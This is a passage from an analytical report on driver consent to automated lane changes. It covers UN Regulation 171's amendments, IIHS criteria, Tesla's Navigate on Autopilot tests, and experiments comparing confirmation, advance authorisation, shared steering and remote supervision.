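Traffic can also make a good decision obsolete within seconds. Suppose that a car in the next lane is 70 metres behind and doing 130 km/h when the driver confirms. The Regulation requires enough room for the approaching car to slow down at no more than 3 metres per second squared and still stay at least one second behind. If the approaching driver starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the first car begins to cross the line, as the rule normally assumes, the necessary gap is about 43 metres:

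- 3 metres that the approaching car gains before it brakes (8.3 m/s × 0.4 s)
- 12 metres that it gains while braking (8.3² ÷ (2 × 3))
- 28 metres that the first car travels in one second

When the driver consents, the gap is large enough. Five seconds later, the approaching car has gained 42 metres and is only 28 metres behind, so the driver's car has to wait before changing lanes. A five-second delay between consent and manoeuvre is realistic because the driver's car must normally indicate for at least three seconds before it crosses the line.

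It is still useful for the driver to check the mirror, because the driver may see a fast car before the sensors do. When the sensors detect nothing behind, the car has to assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond their range, but at no more than 130 km/h. On a German motorway without a speed limit, that vehicle could be doing 180 km/h. The gap would then need to be about 119 metres, but the rule allows a rear sensor with a range of 50 metres.

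Under the first set of amendments, the 01 series (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the car must also detect that the driver has looked where the manoeuvre requires shortly before it starts. The driver's confirmation is therefore not enough if they have not looked at the mirror.

The same amendments also loosened the rule for confirmed manoeuvres. The car must now only "aim" not to start one when one of the conditions fails. The Regulation uses "aim" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. The prohibition is still absolute for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, where there is no driver's decision to act as a safeguard.

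### Keeping the manoeuvre controllable

The driver can still intervene after consenting to a manoeuvre. Regulation 171 requires that everything the system does remain controllable for the driver, including when it fails or reaches its limits. The manufacturer has to allow for the driver's reaction time, so that the driver can intervene safely at any point, even halfway through a lane change.

The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. During a lane change, the car must aim to keep its sideways acceleration to at most 1.5 metres per second squared beyond what the curve of the road produces. Starting from straight travel, a car at that limit moves at most 0.75 metres sideways in the first second. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so a driver who reacts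 within a second can correct the steering before the car crosses the line.

A slower driver has much less chance to intervene. At the same limit, the car can complete its move into the next lane in just over three seconds, and the average take-over time in Zhang and colleagues' review was 2.72 seconds. A driver who waits for the car to move before deciding whether to object may not decide until the manoeuvre is nearly over. Advance notice therefore matters more than the override when the system initiates the manoeuvre.

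The 01 series clarified that the car must end the manoeuvre when the driver steers, unless the driver is steering in the same direction or making a minor correction. Where the car allows hands-off driving, the manufacturer must also count the time the driver needs to respond to an alert and grasp the wheel. Unless the manufacturer can show that the car remains controllable by other means, it must assume this takes at least one second, during which a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 36 metres.

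Regulation 171 defines controllability much as ISO 26262 does, but its general rule sets no percentage of drivers who must succeed. The manufacturer describes its design to the approval authority, which assesses the design. The protection this gives depends on how critically the authority examines the manufacturer's assumptions about drivers.

### From the original text to the 02 series

The original Regulation entered into force on 22 September 2024. It named system-initiated manoeuvres and called for three seconds' notice of them where possible, but it had only the word "Reserved" in place of detailed requirements. The requirements for hands-off driving were also blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the World Forum later adopted a proposal to delete references to system-initiated manoeuvres because they could lead readers to misinterpret the Regulation.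 All 41 countries that voted were in favour.

The 01 series filled in the blanks. None of the countries applying the Regulation objected within six months of being notified, and the amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, as the United Nations (2025) announced. They allow system-initiated manoeuvres only on motorways, including their slip roads, and only while the car requires the driver's hands on the wheel. A lane change under these rules goes as follows:

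1. The car checks that it has not had to tell the driver to look at the road within the past seven seconds.
2. It shows the intended manoeuvre on a display. It adds a sound or vibration, unless it has established that the driver saw the message. Flashing the indicator is not enough.
3. It gives the driver time to refuse in an easily accessible way, or to take over.
4. It applies the same checks as for a confirmed manoeuvre, including whether the driver has looked in the right direction.
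5. If the driver has not refused and the checks succeed, it changes lane.

After a driver refuses a manoeuvre, the car may not start the same manoeuvre again unless the circumstances change or a collision is imminent. Without this rule, a car could keep announcing the same lane change until the driver missed an announcement.

The amendments dropped the three-second minimum for notice. The car must instead aim to give the driver enough time to understand the manoeuvre and the traffic. The time needed depends on how complex the manoeuvre is and how many other road users are nearby. This principle is harder for an authority to test than a fixed number, but it is better because three seconds may be ample on an empty road and too little in dense traffic.

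The 01 series separately allowed hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, with stricter monitoring of the driver's eyes. At 130 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to look at the road after 3.5 seconds of looking away, during which it travels 126 metres. At 60 km/h or less, the limit is 5 seconds. A driver with hands off the wheel can still command or confirm a lane change, but the car can't start one by itself in that mode.

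The 02 series removes this last restriction. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the series as extending system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and to periods when the car does not require hands on the wheel. When the car starts a manoeuvre, the driver may have hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere, including in towns, according to the European Transport Safety Council's statement *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026).

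| Version | Status | Manoeuvres the car may start on motorways | Manoeuvres the car may start on other roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since 22 September 2024 | None | None |
| 01 series | In force since 26 September 2025 | With hands on the wheel | None |
| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026 | With hands on or off the wheel | With hands on the wheel |

UNECE's committee of countries that apply the UN Regulations adopted the 02 series of amendments in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Countries again have six months after notification to object, so the amendments can't take effect before late December 2026.

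Delegates still disagree about whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel on roads that resemble motorways but aren't classed as such. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to allow this on "highway-like roads" at up to 130 km/h under the 01 series. At a meeting in May 2026, an expert from France objected that the idea was meant only for the 02 series, and one from China said it was incompatible with Chinese road classes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). Delegates amended the proposal and sent it to a vote due in November 2026.

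### Stalks, glances and standing settings

Carmakers obtain the driver's consent in several ways, most commonly through the indicator stalk. Ford says that drivers using BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system, can request a lane change by tapping the indicator. Since a 2022 update, the car can also suggest a lane change when traffic ahead is slow, and the driver accepts with the same tap.

BMW introduced confirmation by glance in its 5 Series in 2023. The car suggests a lane change, and the driver accepts by looking at the exterior mirror. This has an advantage over a button, which the driver can press without looking, because checking the mirror is also part of the safety check. But a glance is easier to misread. Drivers look in their mirrors often, and if the suggestion prompts a driver to look before deciding, the car might take that as agreement, so the driver needs a way to cancel.

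Drivers can go further and authorise lane changes in advance with a standing setting. In its April 2019 post *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot*, Tesla told American owners that they could switch off the requirement to confirm lane changes with the stalk. The car would then announce each lane change with a chime and a message, and would also vibrate the steering wheel if the owner had enabled that. The driver could still cancel the change. In Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, the driver can request a lane change with the indicator, or enable automatic lane changes and let the car decide when to pass a slower vehicle.

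An owner who switches off confirmation authorises hundreds of lane changes with one menu choice, perhaps made while parked, before seeing the traffic. This resembles Baum and Laux's anticipatory control. Under Regulation 171, these lane changes would count as system-initiated rather than driver-confirmed, regardless of what the owner agreed to in the menu. The American version of Super Cruise combines hands-free driving with lane changes that the car starts, a combination that the regulation's 01 series forbids and its 02 series allows.

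Standing settings can leave a driver unsure which mode the car is in. Someone who has borrowed the car may expect it to wait for confirmation when it will go ahead without it. The 01 series requires the car to show whether it may start manoeuvres by itself or only after the driver commands or confirms them. The system must also be off whenever the car starts, so the driver has to switch it on for each trip.

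The amendments also require a kind of periodic consent. At least once a month, a car that can start its own manoeuvres must ask the driver, while the car is stationary, to confirm that they have read and understood the information about the system. The interval can rise to three months if the car can tell its users apart. Drivers may well tap "yes" without reading, as people do with software licences, so the answer is poor evidence that they know when the car will act.

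### Why American insurers want a confirmation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety sets a stricter standard than the UN rules. Its ratings of partial automation, first published in March 2024, include the criterion that the driver must initiate or confirm every automated lane change. A system that only notifies the driver before changing lanes fails this criterion, however long the notice and however easily the driver can cancel the change.

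IIHS wants drivers to stay involved in decisions as well as watch the road. Its ratings therefore also favour systems that share the steering with the driver, and cruise control that does not pull away after a long stop without the driver's input. Having to approve each lane change beforehand gives drivers a regular reason to look at the traffic, whereas they can ignore a notice.

This argument about attention is plausible, but it doesn't show that cars asking for confirmation crash less. Drivers may also confirm by habit, as users of other automated systems do. The mirror check in the 01 series partly addresses the concern, because it requires the driver to look even when the car starts the manoeuvre. IIHS's criterion is practical because anyone can test it by ignoring the prompt and seeing whether the car changes lane.

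The ratings are voluntary, and a carmaker can sell a system in the United States that does badly in them.

### Handing over a whole trip

At SAE levels 3 and 4, the person no longer authorises individual manoeuvres. By switching on a level 3 system, the driver authorises everything it may do within its approved conditions. The system then controls when the car brakes, follows another vehicle or, if it can, changes lane. The driver need not supervise these manoeuvres, so a notice before each lane change would serve little purpose.

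UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, governs this arrangement for level 3 systems. When the driver must take over again, the car issues a "transition demand". According to the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, the car must at the same moment suspend any built-in display that the driver is using for something else, such as watching a film. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. Stopping is therefore a third possible result of the driver doing nothing, besides the car waiting or carrying on.

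At level 4 the person may be only a passenger. In a robotaxi run by the American company Waymo, the passenger chooses a destination, presses a button to start the ride and can ask the car to pull over. The passenger is in the loop for the decision to go, but has no part in lane changes and would not know which ones to refuse. Under Regulation 171, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only it can handle every situation reasonably expected in its operating conditions without further human input.

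The World Forum approved the first global rules for these systems in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. A UN Regulation is for countries that recognise each other's approvals, and a global technical regulation also suits countries with other regulatory systems, such as the United States.

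The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The proposed global technical regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and to test virtually, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). They must also document a safety case, a structured argument that the system can perform the entire driving task safely, and keep monitoring the vehicles after sale.

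These duties provide much of the safeguard that the driver's consent provides at level 2. A driver who approves a lane change can check that lane, but a passenger who starts a robotaxi ride can't check anything comparable and relies on the manufacturer's evidence and the authority that examined it. The authority's approval establishes that the car may drive itself under certain conditions, whereas the passenger's permission for a trip shows only that they want it to do so now.

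The Regulation was not yet in force in early October 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the rules will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the countries object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives an earlier expected date, about a month after adoption.

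### The case for letting the car begin, and the case against

Regulation 171 presents driver assistance as a way to increase comfort and reduce the driver's workload. System-initiated manoeuvres further that aim because the driver no longer has to answer a prompt each time the car passes a lorry. Tesla gave a similar reason in 2019, reporting that drivers who had tested lane changes without confirmation found the experience more seamless. This is Tesla's own account of its testers' feedback, and it concerns convenience more than safety.

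There is a better safety argument for making a car able to change lanes without the driver's confirmation. If a driver loses consciousness on a motorway, nobody can confirm a lane change, and a car that can only stop in its lane may cause a crash. The Regulation therefore requires cars with driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes to be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane when the driver does not respond to warnings. A car with this emergency function can still require the driver's confirmation before overtaking in normal driving.

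The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit in Brussels, objected to the 02 series in January 2026, after the UNECE working party on automated vehicles endorsed it. ETSC argues that more capable systems turn drivers into passive supervisors, a role people perform badly. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls it "a recipe for disaster" to have people monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. The driver remains legally responsible for whatever the car does.

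ETSC also doubts the main safeguard, because a camera can establish that a driver is facing the road but not that the driver is thinking about it. The Regulation's own introduction states that driver monitoring cannot at present directly assess cognitive disengagement. This matters because some drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track crashed while looking at the obstacle. The regulators have added other safeguards, such as the notice, the mirror check and the ban on manoeuvres just after a warning. These make it harder for a driver to go through a lane change unaware, but none measures whether the driver has understood the traffic.

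ETSC also complains that the European Union has no central agency that investigates crashes involving these systems, whereas American manufacturers must report such crashes to a federal agency that can order recalls. The 02 series partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authority that approved the vehicle and to submit periodic data, but it does not create the independent European investigator that ETSC wants.

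Norway's delegate raised a related worry at the January session. He welcomed the stronger driver monitoring, but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. An assisted driver is supposed to still be driving, unlike the user of an automated system. When the car initiates an overtaking manoeuvre, steers and controls the speed while the driver's hands are in their lap, the remaining difference is mostly the duty to watch. Defenders of the 02 series can reply that this duty is what separates level 2 from level 3, and that the driver can refuse any manoeuvre. That reply settles the legal classification but doesn't address Norway's concern about how drivers will behave.

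China's delegate asked at the same session whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's delegate asked a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the one before. The working party's chair added that he expected the Regulation to improve safety and would welcome data. Neither chair gave evidence that the earlier versions had worked, and there was probably little to give, because the first rules to allow system-initiated manoeuvres had been binding for less than four months.

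## What does advance authorisation gain in smoothness and lose in intervention?

Advance authorisation lets a car change lane as soon as a gap opens, without prompting the driver and waiting for an answer. But the driver can no longer block a bad lane change by doing nothing, and must notice it and cancel it in time. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many sound lane changes the car would miss while waiting, and how many bad ones a driver would refuse if asked but fail to cancel if only watching.

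### Measuring smoothness and intervention

Engineers can measure several parts of a smooth ride separately. One is jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as a jolt. A car that goes from a steady speed to braking at 2 metres per second squared within half a second has a jerk of 4 metres per second cubed. If it takes two seconds to reach the same braking, the jerk is 1. Low jerk alone doesn't make a ride smooth, because a car stuck behind a lorry for ten minutes also has almost none.

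A test should therefore also record hesitation (the time between a safe gap opening and the lane change starting) and abandoned manoeuvres (the share of announced lane changes that the car doesn't complete). Prompts per hour show how often the car interrupts the driver, and how hard the following driver has to brake shows the disruption to traffic behind. Without the braking measure, a car that cut in front of others could score well, because its own occupants wouldn't feel the other driver's braking.

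The useful measure of intervention is the share of bad manoeuvres that the driver stops in time. The number of interventions per 1,000 kilometres is a poor substitute because it is low both when the car makes few mistakes and when the driver is asleep. To calculate the share, a reviewer also has to find the bad manoeuvres that the driver did not stop. Many of these do not appear in crash records because another driver braked.

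Tests should count needless interventions separately from necessary ones. A driver who grabs the wheel halfway through a safe lane change may swerve back into a space that another car has begun to fill, and a test that only totals interventions would count that swerve as good supervision.

### A lane change at 110 km/h

A driver might take three seconds to confirm a lane change, and a car at 110 km/h covers about 92 metres in that time. The delay is harmless on an open road, but in traffic the gap in the next lane may close before the driver confirms.

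Suppose the car is about to overtake a lorry, and a second car is 60 metres behind in the next lane, doing 130 km/h and gaining 5.6 metres every second. Under the spacing rule in UN Regulation 171, the second car must be at least 38 metres behind when the first crosses the line. Suppose also that the first car always signals for three seconds before crossing and, with advance authorisation, notifies the driver while it signals.

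- With advance authorisation, the car crosses after three seconds. The gap is then 43 metres, so the lane change can go ahead.
- With confirmation, the car waits three seconds for the answer and then signals for three more. The gap has shrunk to 27 metres, so the car has to let the other one pass.

The wait also means the car has to brake harder behind the lorry. If the lorry is doing 90 km/h and the car has 40 metres to match its speed, the car needs to brake at about 0.4 metres per second squared. If the car holds its speed for three seconds while the driver decides, it has 23 metres left and needs to brake at about 0.7. Both are gentle, but the driver would notice the difference if it happened several times an hour.

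Delay can also help by giving the car's sensors more time to detect other vehicles. A car approaching at 160 km/h gains about 42 metres in three seconds and may come within range, or a motorcycle may emerge from behind a van. The sensors would detect both even if the driver never looked up, so the pause provides part of the protection that seems to come from the driver's judgement. A designer could keep that part without requiring anyone's approval by making the car watch the gap for longer before it moves.

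### A thousand proposed lane changes

As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose a car proposes 1,000 lane changes, of which 10 are unsafe. If the driver has to confirm each one, they refuse 8 of the unsafe changes, but 150 of the 990 safe ones lapse because the gap closes or the driver does not answer in time. With advance authorisation, none of the safe changes lapse, but the driver stops only 5 of the unsafe ones.

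Confirmation therefore prevents three more unsafe lane changes but loses 150 opportunities to change lanes, or 50 for each unsafe change prevented. The earlier expected-loss model can compare the two if each is given a cost. If one unsafe lane change in 1,000 leads to a crash costing 100,000, each unsafe change costs 100 on average. If a lapsed lane change costs 1 and a prompt costs 0.10, confirmation saves 3 × 100 = 300 and costs 150 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.10 = 250, so it is slightly better.

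With a margin that small, changing a single assumption can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Saving from confirmation | Cost of confirmation | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 250 | Confirmation |
| Drivers confirm by habit and refuse only 6 of the 10 | 100 | 250 | Advance authorisation |
| Drivers who only watch lose interest and stop only 2 of the 10 | 600 | 250 | Confirmation |
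| Only 1 proposal in 1,000 is unsafe | 30 | 250 | Advance authorisation |
| Each lapsed lane change costs 2 | 300 | 400 | Advance authorisation |
| Earlier prompts cut the lapses to 50 | 300 | 150 | Confirmation |
| Drivers who only watch needlessly abort 20 sound lane changes, at 5 each | 300 | 150 | Confirmation |

Two of these changes concern the driver's attention, and they favour different designs. Drivers who have to confirm may start to do it by reflex, while those who only have to watch may stop watching. The comparison depends on whose attention declines faster, and a test on the first day of ownership can't measure that.

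### Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot

The closest real comparison is Tesla's 2019 option to turn off lane-change confirmation in Navigate on Autopilot, a feature that follows the navigation route on motorways. In announcing the option, Tesla said drivers had travelled more than 66 million miles with the earlier version, in which they confirmed each lane change, and their cars had completed more than 9 million suggested lane changes. That is about one every seven miles, or nine an hour at 65 mph. The announcement did not include the number of suggestions that drivers refused or ignored, which would show what confirmation was preventing.

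Before the release, employees and volunteer testers had driven more than half a million miles with confirmation off. Tesla reviewed the occasions when drivers took over and concluded that the two versions were comparably safe "when used properly", but published no data to support this. American drivers have very roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles, so about one crash would be expected in the whole trial. If switching off confirmation had doubled the risk, about two would be expected, a difference too small to detect from crashes alone. Takeovers are more frequent, but reviewing them misses the bad lane changes that drivers failed to notice.

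Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried the new version on the road a few weeks later. Its report, *Tesla's Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019), said that the car cut in front of others without leaving enough space, and that several law enforcement officials said some of its passes broke state law. The testers often had to stop it from making poor decisions. The car did not seem to react to other vehicles' brake lights or turn signals. According to Engadget (2019), it also had trouble anticipating vehicles approaching fast from behind, which is when a driver has the least time to object.

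The car also disturbed other traffic. HotHardware's *Go Figure, Report Says Tesla's Autopilot Is Far Less Competent Than Human* reports that it was reluctant to merge in heavy traffic and often braked immediately after merging, which surprised the driver behind. Switching off the prompt had removed one kind of interruption, but the ride was still not smooth in other respects. Jake Fisher, who ran the tests, compared overseeing the system to supervising a child at the wheel for the first time. "Monitoring the system is much harder than just changing lanes yourself," he said, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Navigate Is Worse Than Human Driving*.

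Consumer Reports gave no counts, so we can't calculate what share of bad lane changes its testers stopped. It also didn't drive the same routes with confirmation switched on, and its testers were professionals looking for faults. The results support the narrower conclusion that Tesla removed the confirmation in 2019 while the car still made mistakes often enough for a test driver to notice them regularly. In the terms of the invented example, unsafe proposals were probably too common for advance authorisation to be the better choice.

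Tesla's current driver assistance, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), changes lanes without the driver's confirmation and also works in towns. Public evidence on it is patchy. In 2024 AMCI Testing, an American company that evaluates cars, drove more than 1,000 miles with the version then available and reported more than 75 interventions, about one every 13 miles. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. Among other things, the investigators asked whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond.

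Tesla has changed the software many times since then, so neither the test nor the complaints apply to the cars on sale in October 2026. Tesla also publishes the average distance between collisions for cars using the system, but that figure measures the car and the driver together. A long distance could mean that the car rarely errs or that drivers catch most of its errors, and these explanations would have very different implications for removing the driver's consent.

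### What experiments have compared

IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) describes a survey of more than 1,000 American drivers, who overwhelmingly preferred to trigger each automated lane change themselves rather than let the car decide. Tesla's testers had liked the version without confirmation. The two results are compatible, because the testers had volunteered to try unfinished features, while many people in the survey may never have used automated lane changing. Neither result measures how drivers behave on the road.

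In the *Find My Friend* experiment (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2024), 31 young drivers tried a prototype car that looked for a friend of theirs by the roadside. When the car found the friend, it either asked the participant to press a button to approve driving there, or told the participant and went. Each participant tried both versions with three displays, which gave increasing amounts of information about the car's certainty and planned actions.

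Requiring approval made no significant difference to trust, satisfaction or usability, but it increased participants' stress and the demands on their eyes and ears. The displays mattered more for trust, which was highest when the car showed how accurate its identification was and its expected parking location. Some participants still preferred to be asked. One said that without a confirmation there would be no way to correct the car if it had identified the wrong person.

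Zhang, You and colleagues recommend letting the car act by itself with the most informative display. They base this on measures of opinion and workload, and did not measure how many mistaken identifications the drivers caught. A change of destination also leaves much more time to object than a lane change. The experiment therefore supports the claim that approval is a burden more strongly than the claim that drivers can safely do without it.

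In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people in a simulator to accept or reject a car's spoken suggestions about overtaking, choosing a route and avoiding a collision. With no time limit, participants took an average of 3.5 seconds to decide, with a standard deviation of 0.89 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about seven in ten answers would have come too late for a three-second window.

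The participants knew how accurate the car was supposed to be, and followed its suggestions more often at 90% accuracy than at 60%. A further study gave 54 people as little as half a second to decide, and they tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car suggested. A driver who refuses to overtake whenever the decision feels rushed would block unsafe lane changes along with many sound ones. On this evidence, a short confirmation window makes the driver's answer less informative, although it may still be safe.

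These participants pressed keys on a keyboard, and in the study without a time limit the picture froze until they answered. Real traffic would have kept moving, which might have made them answer faster or give up. The 3.5 seconds also cannot simply be added to take-over times from other research, because nobody had to steer or brake.

Crash records don't show whether the driver or the car should start a lane change, because IIHS's research on partial automation compared cars that had it with cars that didn't.

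None of these experiments measured both smoothness and the share of bad manoeuvres that drivers stopped in time. Measuring both is difficult partly because it requires many proposals. Suppose drivers stop 80% of unsafe lane changes with confirmation and 50% without. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 39 unsafe proposals under each design. If one proposal in 100 is unsafe, they would need about 3,900 proposals per design. At nine proposals an hour, that would take more than 400 hours of motorway driving. A simulator can present errors more often, but frequent errors keep drivers more alert than they would be on a real journey.

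### Does a smoother ride make drivers less attentive?

Advance authorisation may also lower the chance of intervention indirectly. At nine lane changes an hour, a driver who has to confirm each one makes a decision about every seven minutes. Without the prompts, a driver could go a whole journey without making one. A smooth ride also removes the harsh braking and hesitant merging that remind people the car can be wrong. The drivers who trusted the highly reliable car on Victor and colleagues' test track had few such reminders before the obstacle appeared.

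If attention fades in this way, a driver who stops 5 in 10 unsafe lane changes in the first week might stop only 2 in 10 after some months, while the car's jerk, abandoned manoeuvres and prompts per hour stay the same or improve.

There is no direct evidence that confirmations prevent this decline. The closest evidence concerns attention reminders. Tesla drivers in IIHS's month-long study learned to respond to them, but the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again once the alerts stopped. A lane-change prompt might likewise regain the driver's attention for a few seconds without affecting it between prompts. Those few seconds are still valuable because they come just before the car changes lanes.

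The moments before a lane change are the worst time for a distraction. A driver who spends 1.5 seconds reading a message at 110 km/h travels 46 metres without looking at the road or the mirrors. Nine such messages in an hour take less than 14 seconds in total, but all of that time falls when the driver should be checking the next lane. One participant in Zhang, You and colleagues' experiment complained of having to attend to the road and the car's questions at the same time. The conflict depends mostly on design. A text message takes time away from the safety check, while a short sound that prompts the driver to look in the mirror uses the same seconds for that check.

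The evidence that badly designed prompts add workload is somewhat better than the evidence that prompts keep drivers attentive. IIHS's scoring is consistent with treating the driver's consent as a secondary safeguard. *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (IIHS, 2024) gives a car 5 demerits if it can start lane changes by itself, compared with 30 for poor driver monitoring and up to 50 for failing to keep features such as seat belts and emergency braking in use. The top overall rating, "good", allows up to 9 demerits, so a car can fail the lane-change criterion and still earn it if the car does well at almost everything else.

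### Giving longer notice

A designer can compromise between asking the driver before every lane change and never asking. The simplest way is to announce each change earlier, so the driver has more time to refuse it.

A doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (Maggi, 2022), provides some evidence on how much time would help. Drivers in simulators who took back control after a period of highly automated driving could cope with lane changes only after about ten seconds, whether they or the car had started the handover. Drivers supervising an assistance system should be ready sooner, because they are supposed to be watching already, but if their minds have wandered, ten seconds is a more realistic guide than three.

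A car that announces a lane change ten seconds ahead travels 306 metres at 110 km/h before it moves over, and a car going 20 km/h faster gains 56 metres on it in that time. The first car would have to predict whether a gap will still exist, and it would often be wrong. It would then abandon lane changes it had announced, and drivers who hear many false announcements learn to ignore them. Long notice suits manoeuvres that can be predicted from the map, such as moving over for an exit or before a lane ends, much better than overtaking in dense traffic, where the opportunity may not exist ten seconds beforehand.

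### Confirming only the unusual manoeuvres

A car could also carry out routine lane changes by itself and ask the driver to confirm only those that seem risky or odd. Suppose that in the invented example it flags 100 of the 1,000 proposals, including 7 of the 10 unsafe ones. If drivers refuse 80% of unsafe proposals when asked and stop 50% when watching, they prevent 5.6 of the 7 and 1.5 of the other 3, or about 7 of the 10. Confirming every lane change would prevent 8, but the driver would answer 1,000 prompts instead of 100, and 150 sound lane changes would lapse instead of about 14. With the same costs as before, this design saves 210 compared with advance authorisation and costs about 24, so it is far better than either extreme.

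People may also answer the rarer prompts more accurately, because they are better at finding errors when errors are more common. Seven in 100 flagged proposals are unsafe, compared with one in 100 overall.

All of this depends on whether the car can identify its doubtful proposals. It can generate many possible paths, count how many meet minimum limits for comfort and safety, and issue a prompt if only a few do. This works for tight gaps, but not for a motorcycle that the sensors have missed, because the car would then count every path as clear. If the flags are no better than chance, the 100 flagged proposals contain only 1 of the 10 unsafe ones, and the design prevents 5.3 instead of 5. The saving of 30 then barely offsets the prompts and lapses.

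Drivers may also assume that the car is sure when it doesn't ask. If they stop only 20% of the unflagged unsafe lane changes instead of 50%, the total stopped falls from 7.1 to 6.2 of 10. That is still better than advance authorisation alone in this example, but the remaining errors are the ones that neither the car nor the driver was prepared for.

### Sharing the steering

In shared control, the driver and the car steer at the same time, so the driver can influence a manoeuvre without a yes or a no. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Oriented Cooperative Driving Approach*, describe a design in which the driver signals a lane change and the car checks whether it is safe. If it is, the car plans a path that follows the driver's intention. If not, it plans a safe path instead. The angle of the front wheels is a weighted average:

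δ = λδₐ + (1 − λ)δₕ

Here δₐ is the car's target angle, δₕ is the driver's, and λ is the car's share of control, from 0 to 1. The software adjusts λ continuously according to the driver's state and other inputs. Wang, Pang and colleagues report that, in simulations and experiments with drivers, this method produced better driving performance and less conflict between driver and car than other cooperative methods.

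The formula also shows how blending can weaken a veto. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the car wants to turn the wheels 2 degrees to the left for a lane change that the driver thinks is unsafe. If the driver only holds the steering straight, the wheels still turn 1.4 degrees. To keep going straight, the driver would have to steer 4.7 degrees to the right. At a λ of 0.9, it would take 18 degrees, and at 1 the driver has no effect. Giving a distracted driver less control protects against a clumsy reaction, but it also makes a late and correct one harder. A car with this design therefore needs a separate way to cancel, such as a firm push on the wheel that sets λ to 0.

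Whether drivers welcome steering help seems to depend on who started the change of control. In Maggi's experiments, assistance was very useful when the system had handed control back, especially in the first five seconds, when drivers were not yet committed to steering. When drivers had taken control themselves, assistance did not help, and sometimes caused steering conflicts and made the drive less comfortable. A driver who grabs the wheel to stop a lane change has made a decision, so the car should yield quickly.

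IIHS suggests that having to reactivate lane centring repeatedly may discourage drivers from intervening, so it should also be easy to resume after they do. In its survey of 1,260 owners, those whose cars allow shared steering were 26% to 29% more likely to say they would move to one side of the lane when passing a badly positioned trailer. Most owners believed their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so the difference probably came more from habit than from knowledge of the system.

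### Correcting the car's predictions

Drivers can also help by telling the car what they expect other road users to do and letting it decide how to respond. For example, a driver may see that the slow lane is about to end and a lorry will have to pull out, while the car predicts from the lorry's position and speed that the lorry will go straight on.

In *Hybrid Eyes*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2022) built such a system on automation that Honda's researchers had already demonstrated on public motorways. The driver looks at a vehicle and taps the steering wheel twice. An eye tracker identifies the vehicle, and the software then plans as if that vehicle were about to move into the car's lane. The car may slow down, change lane or, if there is enough room, do nothing.

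Fifteen people tried the feature in a simulator, and also drove without it before and after. On average, the number of times the car followed another by less than two seconds fell from 7.0 to 4.8, and the total time spent that close fell by a fifth. Larger gaps leave more room for gentle braking, so both smoothness and safety margin improved. Participants' ratings of trust and overall experience did not change significantly.

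Only about half of the inputs changed what the car did. Sometimes no change was necessary, and sometimes the software ignored a vehicle because it was more than 100 metres away. Nine of the 15 participants found it annoying or confusing when nothing noticeable happened, and 11 said the car's behaviour after an input was sometimes unclear. Five disliked it when the car reacted at once, partly because they did not know what the surrounding traffic was doing. A few felt obliged to keep pointing things out, which made the car seem less competent.

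The sample was small and mostly male, and the researchers discarded 20 clips because of unstable steering in the simulator. They also chose situations they knew their system handled poorly, so the benefit in ordinary traffic is probably smaller. Still, this is the only one of the experiments in which human input made the car's driving measurably smoother, and the car did not have to wait for an answer.

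This method does not replace a veto, because a driver can warn the car about a lorry that may pull out but cannot, in this design, object to a planned lane change. It also needs a driver who looks further ahead than the car does. A driver who has stopped paying attention won't mark any vehicles, and the car will drive as it would have without the driver's input.

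## What changes when one remote supervisor serves many vehicles?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can refuse a lane change or take the wheel. People in an operations centre help it over a data link, and each of them serves many vehicles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 people on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. They answer questions sent by the cars' software, one car at a time, and do not watch the cars continuously.

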